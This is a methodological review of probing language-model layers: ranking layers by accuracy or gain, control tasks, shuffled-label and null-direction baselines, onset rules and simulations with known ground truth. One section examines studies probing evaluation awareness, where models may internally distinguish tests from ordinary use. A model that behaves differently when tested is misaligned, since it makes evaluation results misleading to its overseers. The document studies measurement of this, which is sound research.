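Unusual parts of speech come later than usual ones when ranked by the layer with the highest accuracy, but earlier when ranked by the layer with the largest gain. Grandparents come later than parents by highest accuracy and by share of early gains, but not by largest gain. Only the order of the two part-of-speech tasks by highest accuracy held in all seven models.

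Early layers probably dominate partly because the same improvement in class separation adds less accuracy when accuracy is already high. If four layers in turn each raise d-prime by 1, the accuracy of a halfway cut between two classes rises from 50% to 69%, 84%, 93% and 98%, with gains of 19, 15, 9 and 4 points. This may affect the results for parts of speech, where accuracy is high. It explains less for the parent and grandparent tasks, where accuracy in the Czech model, for example, stayed around 40% or lower. Kunz and Kuhlmann also replaced negative gains with zero before computing the shares, so random error in a layer that adds nothing counts as a small gain. This inflates the combined share of the later layers, which are more numerous, so the true share of the early layers may be higher than the table shows.

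Measuring only what each layer adds misses what it loses, and an apparent loss may be only a change of format. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, including recent ones such as Llama 3.1. Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form best in the early layers and much less well later. In DeBERTa, accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy fell less with nonlinear probes, so some of the information remained in a form that linear probes can't use. Accuracy for grammatical form, such as tense or number, stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in nearly all models and languages, so those curves have no meaningful peak.

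### The belief layer

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, apply the same concern to mean-difference vectors, arguing that the most accurate layer may only be retaining a concept that the model formed in a much earlier layer. They instead choose the "belief layer", where the probe score rises most steeply from one layer to the next, provided accuracy there is within a few percent of its maximum. They tested four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16, with 5,000 texts per class.

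| Concept | Gemma: belief layer (accuracy) | Llama: belief layer (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 22 (90.0%) | 14 (90.9%) |
| Sentiment | 21 (80.1%) | 15 (63.0%) |
| Multi-step reasoning | 15 (87.6%) | 9 (76.5%) |
| Truthfulness | 14 (88.2%) | 1 (55.2%) |

The score in question is the average projection of texts with the concept onto the direction of v. Palit and colleagues scale that direction to length 1 but leave the activations at their raw size. With c for the midpoint between the two class means and u for the direction, the average score is

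u·c + ‖v‖/2

Only ‖v‖/2 measures the difference between the classes. u·c reflects an offset that both classes share, and it can jump when that offset changes or when u turns towards it. Along their own mean-difference vector, texts with the concept always score higher on average than texts without it, at least in the training data. Palit and colleagues interpret the reasoning prompts' score of −21.4 at layer 15 in Gemma as an absence of reasoning signal, but a negative score shows only that the shared offset points away from u.

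The other problem is that the residual stream grows across layers. Uniform growth doesn't affect probe accuracy, but it raises a positive raw score by a larger amount at each layer, so the steepest rise comes at the last one. In this respect, the steepest rise in an unnormalised score is a less reliable guide than the highest accuracy. Growth would produce late belief layers like those for toxicity and sentiment, though the residual stream grows less in Gemma-2-2B than in most models. The toxicity result is also suspicious because Palit and colleagues found that two first-layer features, which respond to insults and slurs, carried most of the signal in the probe's decisions. It is hard to see why the model would then be constructing the concept at layer 22.

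A normalised score makes the steepest rise more useful. In the restaurant model, d-prime at the full stop jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 6, then rises gradually to 2.5 over the next nine layers as the noise falls. The steepest rise correctly identifies layer 6, while the peak is at layer 15. Choosing the layer with the steepest rise would still fail if the noise dropped abruptly in one layer, and at the answer position it would pick layer 24, where the model copies in the verdict. This rule also always returns a layer, unlike an onset rule, which requires the signal to exceed chance. Llama's belief layer for truthfulness has an accuracy of 55.2%, barely better than guessing.

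The ablations test whether the probe score and the next token depend on different features, which is a narrower question than which layer to choose. Palit and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with a transcoder, a separately trained network that expresses their outputs as a small number of active features. They traced which features raised the probe score at the belief layer and which raised the model's score for its next token, then removed either the probe-only or the token-only features. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and the sentiment score from 28.3 to −12.1 without changing the next token. For truthfulness, the score fell from 41.9 to 29.8, and the next token changed in 25% of cases. Removing the token-only features changed the next token in 92% to 100% of cases and moved the probe scores by less than 1 unit.

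This is good evidence that the tracing works and that a model can represent toxicity through features that don't determine its next word. But much of the contrast follows from how the features were selected, because each group contains the features that the tracing had linked to one outcome and not the other. Any token features after the belief layer could not have affected the score there. Supporting the choice of the belief layer would require repeating the ablations at the most accurate layer and at arbitrary ones, but Palit and colleagues report them only at belief layers.

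Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of the traced network of features predicts a probe's accuracy at each layer. In Gemma, predictions from 35 properties of the network's shape had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true accuracies. A baseline that used only the layer number, predicting the average accuracy of all concepts at that layer, reached 0.08. This understates the influence of depth, because concepts differ in overall accuracy and the baseline doesn't account for that. After they subtracted each concept's average, the baseline rose to 0.59, compared with 0.93 for the network properties. In Llama, the same adjustment lowered the correlation for the network properties to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero.

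## Controls with shuffled labels, random directions and surface features

Chance accuracy is often too weak a baseline for a probe. If a probe classifies 80% of texts correctly at its best layer, where guessing would get 50%, a probe on the raw embeddings might still reach 75%. The best of 30 layers would also probably exceed 50% even if none of them held any information about the concept. To find out how much of a score such causes can explain, researchers repeat the whole procedure after removing the concept from one part of it, such as the labels, the trained weights or the direction.

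### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels and used the same label wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

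On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real tags may come from its greater capacity and not be evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. The whole gain comes from the control task, where accuracy fell by 6 points because words are harder to recognise from the second layer. A layer that merely lost word identity would gain selectivity in the same way, so the higher selectivity doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The result does fit conditional probing, where also giving the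 probe the word's embedding halved the first layer's advantage on coarse tags.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise the control task itself in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so a probe that only memorises each word's label does best on it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who already has the activations, which they argue removes the need to tune the probe until it becomes selective.

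Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for trained probes, which have many weights to adjust. A linear probe for 45 tags, for example, has 45 weights for every dimension of the activations. A mean-difference vector has no weights to tune, and it can't classify new texts by memorising old ones. The choice of texts that define it can still make it misleading, so a control has to change those texts or their labels.

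The broader idea is to keep whatever structure a probe could exploit and randomise the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain their performance.

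### Embeddings and untrained models

Shuffling all the labels is a much easier test to pass. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports probes that sort texts into ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class mean, selected layer | 52.1% |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Weighted word counts, no language model | 54.6% |
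| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The shuffled labels show that the probe works only when its training data contains a real link between texts and emotions. Comparisons with the embeddings and word counts are needed to see that the first 11 layers raised accuracy by only 9 points. The nearest-mean classifier, the closest of these methods to a mean-difference vector, did slightly worse than counting words.

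An embedding baseline can only detect cues in the tokens it includes. For *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) generated short texts with and without concepts such as ambition and envy, matching each pair in sentence structure. Probes on the final token of Llama-3-8B scored near 50% at the embedding layer and well above 50% at every later layer. The low score at the embedding layer is expected, because the final token's embedding contains almost no information about the rest of the text. The rise confirms that the blocks brought relevant information to the final position, but they may only have copied a few telling words there. Showing that they did more would require a baseline that includes all the words.

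Another baseline uses the same architecture with random weights. Its blocks still mix information between positions but have learned nothing from language. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies. At every layer of BERT, probes on the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies.

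A third test used copies of Pythia-160M that kept the trained embeddings but had random blocks. Probes on the embeddings alone predicted the coordinates of places from their names with an R² of about 0.45. By the last layer, the random blocks had lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained blocks had raised it slightly. The last layer therefore appears to contribute more when the baseline is the random blocks rather than the embeddings, because the random blocks damage information that the embeddings already provided.

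A layer that does no better than an untrained model may still contain the information. For example, much of the information about a word's part of speech is in its embedding and remains after passing through blocks with random weights. A layer that beats both baselines has learned something that helps the probe, but that could be the topic or format of the texts instead of the concept.

### The best of many layers

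Choosing the peak layer inflates its score. Suppose 29 layers contain no information about a concept and their scores are independent. Each has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%.

The remedy is to search the null in the same way. Researchers shuffle the labels, recompute the score at every layer, keep the highest score, and repeat this a few hundred times. They then compare the real maximum with these null maxima:

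p = (1 + number of null maxima at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Vicidomini ran a shuffled-label control on 45 pairs of true and false statements, swapping the labels at random within pairs. Over 200 shuffles, the best AUROC across 29 layers averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in one shuffle out of twenty. With the true labels, the best AUROC was 0.938, higher than in any shuffle, which gives p = 1/201. Choosing the best layer inflates this score, but explains only about a fifth of the difference between it and the chance level of 0.5.

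Each label shuffle must be applied to all layers. Errors are similar in neighbouring layers, so testing 29 layers amounts to far fewer than 29 independent tests, and shuffling separately for each layer would make the threshold too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the procedure to Westfall and Young (1993) and uses it for similarities between models, where the search covers every pair of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does the same. Shared shuffles are also essential for onset rules that require several consecutive layers to exceed chance, such as the rule in *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026).

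Choosing the layer on some texts and scoring it on others also removes the bias. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,089 locations in a model. It uses the shuffled maximum, and it also chooses locations on three text templates and scores them on a fourth. *Excess Separability* (2026) avoids the search by fixing a single comparison in advance.

If the maximum score across layers exceeds its null distribution, the concept is readable somewhere in the network. A claim about location requires evidence that the best layer scores higher than its neighbours, which this test doesn't provide.

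### Two claims about evaluation awareness

Two studies of evaluation awareness made claims that depend on the best layer. In this literature, evaluation awareness means that a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. It matters for safety because test results are misleading if a model behaves differently when tested.

Both studies built a mean-difference vector at every layer by contrasting the two possible answers to about 200 multiple-choice questions. One such question was whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. The studies then projected 400 new texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset onto each layer's vector. Half of these texts were labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. Each model's result was the score of its best layer.

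In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness increases with model size according to a power law. Their main analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that Qwen may have seen test material during training. When they tried three chat templates (the formatting that marks who is speaking) on GPT-OSS-20B, the default template produced much higher peaks than the other two, an early sign that the wording around a text matters.

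Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen, testing six of its sizes along with three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2:

| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
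| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

The scores do not rise steadily with size in Qwen, and they fall in Gemma. Manek's main claim is that the peak moves from late layers in smaller models to early layers in larger ones. Manek cautiously suggests one possible explanation, that larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt.

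That explanation can't be right for the 14B model. Its curve peaks at a relative depth of 0.021, which is layer 1 of 48. Manek numbers the layers from 1 and measures the residual stream before each block, so at layer 1 the stream still consists of token embeddings. The direction there is the difference between the embeddings of the two answer letters, and a text's score depends only on which tokens it contains.

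### Different wordings give different directions

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much such results depend on the wording that announces a test. Noël wrote six passages that present a task as an evaluation, such as a trial under live supervision, and six that present it as ordinary use, such as a private everyday chat. Pairing each evaluation passage with each ordinary-use passage gives 36 pairs of framings, which Noël placed around identical task texts in ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

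Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, which corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees. Using the last token instead of an average over tokens changed these cosines little, to 0.984 and 0.352 respectively.

The average cosine of 0.375 overstates how similar the directions are when both framings change. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all pairs, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the framing for ordinary use. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 between directions that share the evaluation framing, 0.59 between those that share the ordinary framing, and 0.27 between those that share neither. The average over all combinations is 0.375.

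The near-perfect agreement within a pair of framings is unsurprising, because the task text is identical on both sides and cancels, leaving almost the same difference in wording for every text. The direction computed from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction.

The framing also determined whether larger models scored higher. Across the four Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, Noël correlated the best layer's distance from an AUROC of 0.5 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs of framings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. When the evaluation framing was the supervised trial, the correlation was +0.94 if contrasted with an agent partway through a job, −0.02 with a production service, and −0.82 with a private chat.

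A correlation across only four models can easily be extreme. In the private-chat case, the scores were 0.242, 0.187, 0.186 and 0.188, so the trend comes from one small model scoring higher than the rest. But when Noël refitted the slopes on separate halves of the scoring texts, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, so they are not just noise from those texts. Two further families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative trends, though most framings gave positive ones (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2).

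Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen 2.5 scores, but 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. Adding more scoring texts would barely make the ranking more reliable, because different framings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine pairs of framings, if the true differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest.

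### Words that give away the label

The scoring texts also differ in format. Those labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as ordinary use are real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to tests, while "write" and "me" pointed to requests. Text length alone gave 0.595. Any direction related to format could therefore separate these texts. The 0.993 doesn't show that the word-count classifier is a better detector than the published directions, because it was trained on labels from this set and they were not.

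Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this more directly by applying the format of one kind of prompt to the other. Probes trained on the usual contrast stopped generalising, and their output varied largely with the format.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how correlation between concepts affects a probe's ability to isolate them. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and varied how often two properties occurred together, such as a positive tone and a scientific topic. Probes isolated each concept consistently until the correlation in the training texts reached about 0.5, and did worse beyond that. If almost every test in the training texts is multiple-choice and almost every ordinary request is not, the correlation between being a test and being multiple-choice is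 far above 0.5.

A probe can be accurate even when it relies partly on features other than the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts in an image network. For each concept, they collected the probe's false positives, then trained a new probe to distinguish these from other images without the concept. The new probes were trained on no images containing the concept, but they classified 74% of test images correctly, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing. Part of this accuracy is due to the design, because the false positives are images whose activations lie along the original probe's direction. The new probe therefore partly relearns that direction, including whatever in it does represent the concept.

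### How well a null direction scores

A null direction shows how much of a score comes from the scoring texts and the search over layers. Noël built such directions from the questions that Manek had released. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the activations on question i with its two answers, the real direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The null version gives each difference a random sign:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ either +1 or −1

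The texts, the pairing and the search for the best layer stay the same, but on average the direction no longer favours the answer that indicates a test. Noël compared each published score for the four smaller Qwen 2.5 models with the scores of 200 such directions. Manek's code contains two ways of formatting the prompts, and there is no record of which one produced the results, so Noël tested both.

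The null directions' average scores were 70% to 116% of the published scores, and they exceeded the published scores in two of the eight comparisons, both for the 7B model. That model's published distance from 0.5 was 0.190, while the null directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. For the 0.5B model, the published distance of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the null average with one format but only 0.2 with the other. No model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the null average with both formats.

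It may seem odd that a direction without the concept can score so well. A random direction in d dimensions captures only about 1/d of the squared difference between two class means, but it also captures about 1/d of the total variance. The two factors cancel, so the typical d-prime along a random direction is

d′ ≈ ‖δ‖ / √tr(Σ)

where δ is the difference between the class means of the scoring texts and Σ is their within-class covariance matrix. This is the normalised separation S. Texts that differ as much as multiple-choice questions and user requests will therefore separate somewhat along almost any direction. Noël's calculation predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the measured value was 0.599. Choosing the best layer, and counting an AUROC below 0.5 as separation too, raises the score further. A random direction is thus a demanding control for reading a concept, although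 it was a weak one for Henry's ablations.

Noël also tried using purely random vectors, changing gradually from layer to layer, as null directions. Over longer distances, these vectors changed faster than the real directions, which gave the search more independent tries and often produced a higher null score. A null score that is too high would make it too easy to dismiss a real result, so Noël relies mainly on the random signs.

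*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six newer models and concludes that all of them distinguish tests from ordinary use internally. On Noël's scoring texts, null directions also reached about 0.7 in the 7B model. They could score lower on the newer study's prompts, but finding out requires testing null directions on those prompts.

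### What the reanalysis does to the two claims

Noël tested Manek's claim about depth by resampling the scoring texts and locating the peak each time. The peak layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the least stable one. Some models had the same peak in every sample, while others had as many as 11 different ones. The curves are nearly flat at the top, so small changes in the texts can change which layer scores highest. Noël concludes that the depth may well shift with model size, but that the peak's position is too imprecise to establish this.

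The resampling alone does not refute the claim, because Manek's peaks moved from 97% of the depth in the 3B model to 2% in the 14B model, far more than the median range of 26%. Whether that shift is real depends on how stable the peaks are in those two models. But resampling the scoring texts understates the uncertainty, because it leaves the direction and its wording fixed. In Henry's survey, new contrast texts moved the peaks by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Even a perfectly stable peak at the embeddings would not show where the 14B model processes evaluation awareness.

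The claim by Chaudhary and colleagues that scores rise with model size held up better. Noël estimated how much of each model's score came from choosing the best of many layers, and the median was 30%. This share hardly grew with model size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could apply only this correction, because testing null directions would have required the original contrast texts and new runs of 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

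Even so, the remaining evidence for "predictable" scaling is modest. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.561 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.83, if the models are treated as independent. Two of the released score files also store layers and texts in the opposite order from the others. Reading these files as stored reproduces the published figure, but correcting the order does not. The sign of the relationship with model size depends on which reading is right. Noël takes no position on which is right and has contacted the authors.

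Excluding Qwen is also hard to justify from the scores alone. The smaller Qwen models outscored the larger ones in 18 of Noël's 36 pairs of framings. If the small models had seen test material in training, they would probably score unusually high under any framing. Manek looked for memorisation of the scoring texts and found none, though that comparison also mixed multiple-choice questions with free-form text.

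Noël's main estimates of variance, and the figure of nine pairs of framings, come from only four Qwen 2.5 models, and the effect sizes did not carry over to Qwen3 and OLMo-2. Noël also designed the 36 pairs rather than sampling them from published work, so they may vary more than the wordings researchers normally use. Most importantly, the reanalysis concerns a way of measuring evaluation awareness, not whether models represent being tested. They may do so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports Devbunova's finding that probes recover a genuine signal of context when format and context don't predict each other in the training texts.

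## Simulations in which the true layer is known

Shuffled labels and null directions show how high a score can get by chance, but not whether a method picks the right layer. Nobody knows the right layer in an ordinary trained model, so if one method picks layer 9 and another picks layer 24, researchers can't tell which is closer. To measure how many layers off a method is, they have to plant the signal themselves or build a model whose workings they know in advance.

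In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues used planted signals to test rules for finding an onset, the first layer at which a signal reliably exceeds chance. They chose the onset over the peak, the layer with the highest score, partly because the highest of many noisy scores is inflated and partly because they wanted to know where information first becomes available rather than where it is easiest to read.

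### A signal planted at stage 20

The artificial data imitate proteins because the real study was of a model of protein structure. Each of the 200 artificial proteins is a chain of 40 to 90 residues (the building blocks of a protein), and every residue has a 32-number vector at each of 65 stages, which stand for layers. About 12% of residues belong to a pocket, the place where another molecule binds. From a chosen stage onwards, the pocket residues' vectors contain an extra signal that lies along a fixed direction and grows smoothly from zero, so anything a probe finds before that stage is noise.

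The noise at each stage is partly a copy of the noise at the stage before:

ε(ℓ) = ρ·ε(ℓ−1) + √(1−ρ²)·η(ℓ)

Here η(ℓ) is fresh noise, and the square root keeps the total variance constant. The stages are independent when ρ = 0. Setting ρ = 0.9 gives neighbouring stages a correlation of 0.9, to imitate a residual stream.

This correlation matters because many onset rules require several consecutive layers above a threshold, on the assumption that chance rarely produces such a run. If scores are independent and each has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, three given layers all exceed it once in 8,000 tries. But if the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, then when one layer exceeds the threshold by chance, the next has a 64% probability of exceeding it too.

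The table gives the onset that each rule found, with a 95% interval from resampling the proteins.

| Planted signal | True onset | Three stages, ρ = 0 | Three stages, ρ = 0.9 | Five stages, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 (14–20) | 20 (0–21) | 20 (20–21) |
| Strong, early | 5 | 5 (5–5) | 5 (0–5) | 5 (1–5) |
| Weak | 20 | 22 (0–23) | 1 (0–22) | 20 (0–22) |
| None | – | None found | None found | None found |

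With correlated noise, the three-stage rule placed the weak signal at stage 1, 19 stages too early. Requiring five stages placed it correctly. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues' claim that the failure is confined to weak signals is doubtful, because the strong and weak data both contain only noise before stage 20, so an early false alarm should be about equally likely in either. Under the three-stage rule, the interval for the strong signal also reaches back to stage 0.

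The five-stage rule's result for the weak signal was probably partly luck too, since its interval still covers 22 stages. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues sensibly advise treating an onset with such a wide interval as unresolved. The table appears to use one simulated data set per cell, so it shows that a 19-stage error can happen but not how often.

### Calibrating the rule

They measured how often false alarms occurred on real curves from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. Its 48 blocks update a running representation much as transformer layers do. A probe at each block predicted which residues belong to a pocket.

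The first step is to shuffle the pocket labels within each protein, which keeps the number of pocket residues in each protein the same. For contrast pairs, the equivalent is to swap labels within pairs, as Vicidomini did. As in any search over layers, each shuffle is used at every layer, so it produces a null curve across the layers. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues made 100 such curves for each group of proteins, training new probes for every shuffle.

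Next comes a separate threshold for each layer, because probes may fit noise more easily at some layers than at others. With B null curves and a permitted error rate α, the threshold τ(ℓ) is the k-th smallest null score at that layer, where

k = (1 − α)(B + 1), rounded up

For 100 curves and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 96th score. In Boltz-1 the thresholds hardly varied with depth, so a single threshold would have worked almost as well. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also takes its threshold from ranked null scores. It then divides the excess over the threshold by the largest possible excess, so that zero means "no better than chance" even when chance levels differ.

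The onset is the first layer ℓ for which the real score M exceeds the threshold at that layer and the next four:

M(ℓ+j) > τ(ℓ+j) for j = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

The final test applies the rule to each null curve in turn, using thresholds computed from the other 99. Any onset the rule finds is a false alarm. If the tested curve were included, it would help raise the thresholds it has to exceed, and the false-alarm rate would look lower than it is.

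| Consecutive layers required | False alarms across the four groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% |
| 2 | 22–32% |
| 3 | 12–17% |
| 4 | 5–9% |
| 5 | 4–7% |
| 6 | 3–5% |
| 7 | 2–4% |

If the 48 layers were independent, the single-layer rule would give false alarms 91% of the time and the three-layer rule only about 0.5% of the time. Because the layers are correlated, the single-layer rule gives somewhat fewer false alarms than that, and the three-layer rule gives more than 20 times as many. 100 curves are too few to tell whether four, five or six layers is best, because a rate near 5% has a standard error of about 2 points. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had used the simulation to fix the number at five beforehand.

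*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies the single-layer rule to language models, defining onset as the first layer where a probe reaches 60% accuracy. This threshold is stricter when there are more test texts. A probe performing at chance will reach 60% at a given layer about 10% of the time with 50 texts and 0.3% of the time with 200. For one of its data sets, the paper also requires probes to beat a word-count baseline by 10 points. This is a useful check on whether wording explains the accuracy, but it does not rule out probes reaching the threshold by chance.

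Neuroscientists met these problems earlier, when locating effects in time rather than in layers. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020), in *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, discuss consecutive thresholds as a way to handle testing every moment of a recording, where the usual corrections can be too strict for small samples. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, makes a more basic objection. An onset is a change from the sustained absence of an effect to its sustained presence, and separate tests at each moment don't test for that change. Likewise, a layer below the threshold may have an effect but too little data to detect it. In Rousselet's simulations, an algorithm that searches directly for a change point located onsets better than moment-by-moment tests did. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues acknowledge this result but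 kept their rule because they had registered it in advance.

### When the signal is there from the start

The study's planned comparison failed for a different reason. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues divided the proteins into four groups, according to whether the model's training data included related proteins and similar pockets. They expected a later onset for unfamiliar proteins. But the probe exceeded its threshold at all 48 blocks in every group, so the onset was always the first block.

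They had prepared a second measure for this case, the accumulation depth. It is the first layer that reaches 90% of the gain over the first layer's score:

M(ℓ) ≥ M(0) + 0.9 × (highest M − M(0))

Measuring the gain instead of the absolute score prevents a high starting score from determining the result. The accumulation depth was 22 for familiar proteins with unfamiliar pockets, and 14, 15 and 17 for the other groups. Familiar proteins with unfamiliar pockets also had the greatest depth with two other sets of features, but the order of the other three groups changed. None of these depths has a confidence interval.

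Accumulation depth shares some of the peak's weakness because it depends on the highest score. Suppose a curve rises from 0.60 to 0.80 by layer 12 and then stays level. The target is 0.78, which the curve reaches by layer 12. If noise lifts layer 35 to 0.83, the target becomes 0.807 and the accumulation depth jumps to layer 35. Rousselet adds that measures based on a fraction of the peak are late by definition when used as onsets, so accumulation depth shouldn't be read as the layer where a signal starts.

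### What carries over to language models

The procedure carries over well, because shuffling once for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, however strong it is.

The run length of five does not carry over to real models. Five layers are nearly a third of a 16-layer model, and if researchers sample every fourth layer, five consecutive samples span 17 layers. In a much deeper model, where each block changes the stream less, five could be too few. The simulation also assumed a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent stages, which falls to 0.12 over 20 stages, whereas a residual stream can carry an accidental difference between two sets of texts through to the last layer. Researchers therefore have to set the run length from null curves for their own model and texts.

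Onsets will often be as uninformative in language models as in Boltz-1. The emotion probe that did far better than guessing on token embeddings alone has its onset before the first block. All the concepts that Abdelwahab and colleagues studied at the final token have their onset at layer 1.

When two concepts have different measured onsets, the cause can be a difference in signal strength rather than timing. For example, if two concepts start at layer 10 and their d-primes grow by 0.2 and 0.1 per layer, they reach a threshold of 0.6 at layers 13 and 16. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues propose simulating pairs of signals with the same onset and different strengths, and treating a measured delay as real only if it exceeds the simulated delay. They don't subtract the simulated delay, because its size depends on arbitrary choices such as how steeply the signal rises.

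The simulation mostly doesn't test the problems with peaks, because its signal only rises, its noise has constant variance, and nothing else in it grows with depth. It also contains no misleading wording, which would have a real onset of its own that even a perfectly calibrated rule would detect.

### Transformers with known internal variables

Other researchers have built transformers whose inner workings they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the program determines which layer computes each variable. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) supplies 121 such programs with their compiled transformers. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar". Most weights and activations in these models are zero, so a method can succeed on them and fail on a trained network.

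In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic versions by training 86 small transformers, each to follow a known program. During training, they swapped activations between inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised the network when its output differed from the program's. They also swapped the activations of components that have no role in the program, and penalised any effect on the output. In one model, each of the program's steps occupies an entire layer, which would suit a test of layer curves. But they used the benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits (the components and connections that perform a task), and scored the methods by connection, not by layer.

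A method that ranks well on an ordinary model can rank poorly on one whose circuit is known. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB* that patching connections one at a time was among the best methods for reproducing GPT-2's behaviour on a task about names. But on a small transformer trained to perform the same task with a known circuit, the method's AUROC for picking out the true connections was 0.28, against 0.44 for random scores. They could detect this failure only because they knew the circuit, though this is only one model and they used fewer examples for this slow method.

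*MIB* also scores methods by layer, for variables that language models are believed to use. For multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, it swapped the whole residual vector between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The answer did so in 100% of cases at the best layer and 61% on average across layers. Success at the last layer and token is guaranteed, because the model's answer is computed from that vector. With a subspace trained for the purpose, the figures were 97% and 95%, so the best layer for that method is almost no evidence of where the variable is located.

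The variables in this part of *MIB* are hypotheses, so there is no true layer to compare with. Every method performed at chance in finding a "carry the one" variable for addition in Gemma, which could mean either that the methods failed or that Gemma adds in some other way. Results also depend on the choice of method, since nonlinear methods did substantially better on the same benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

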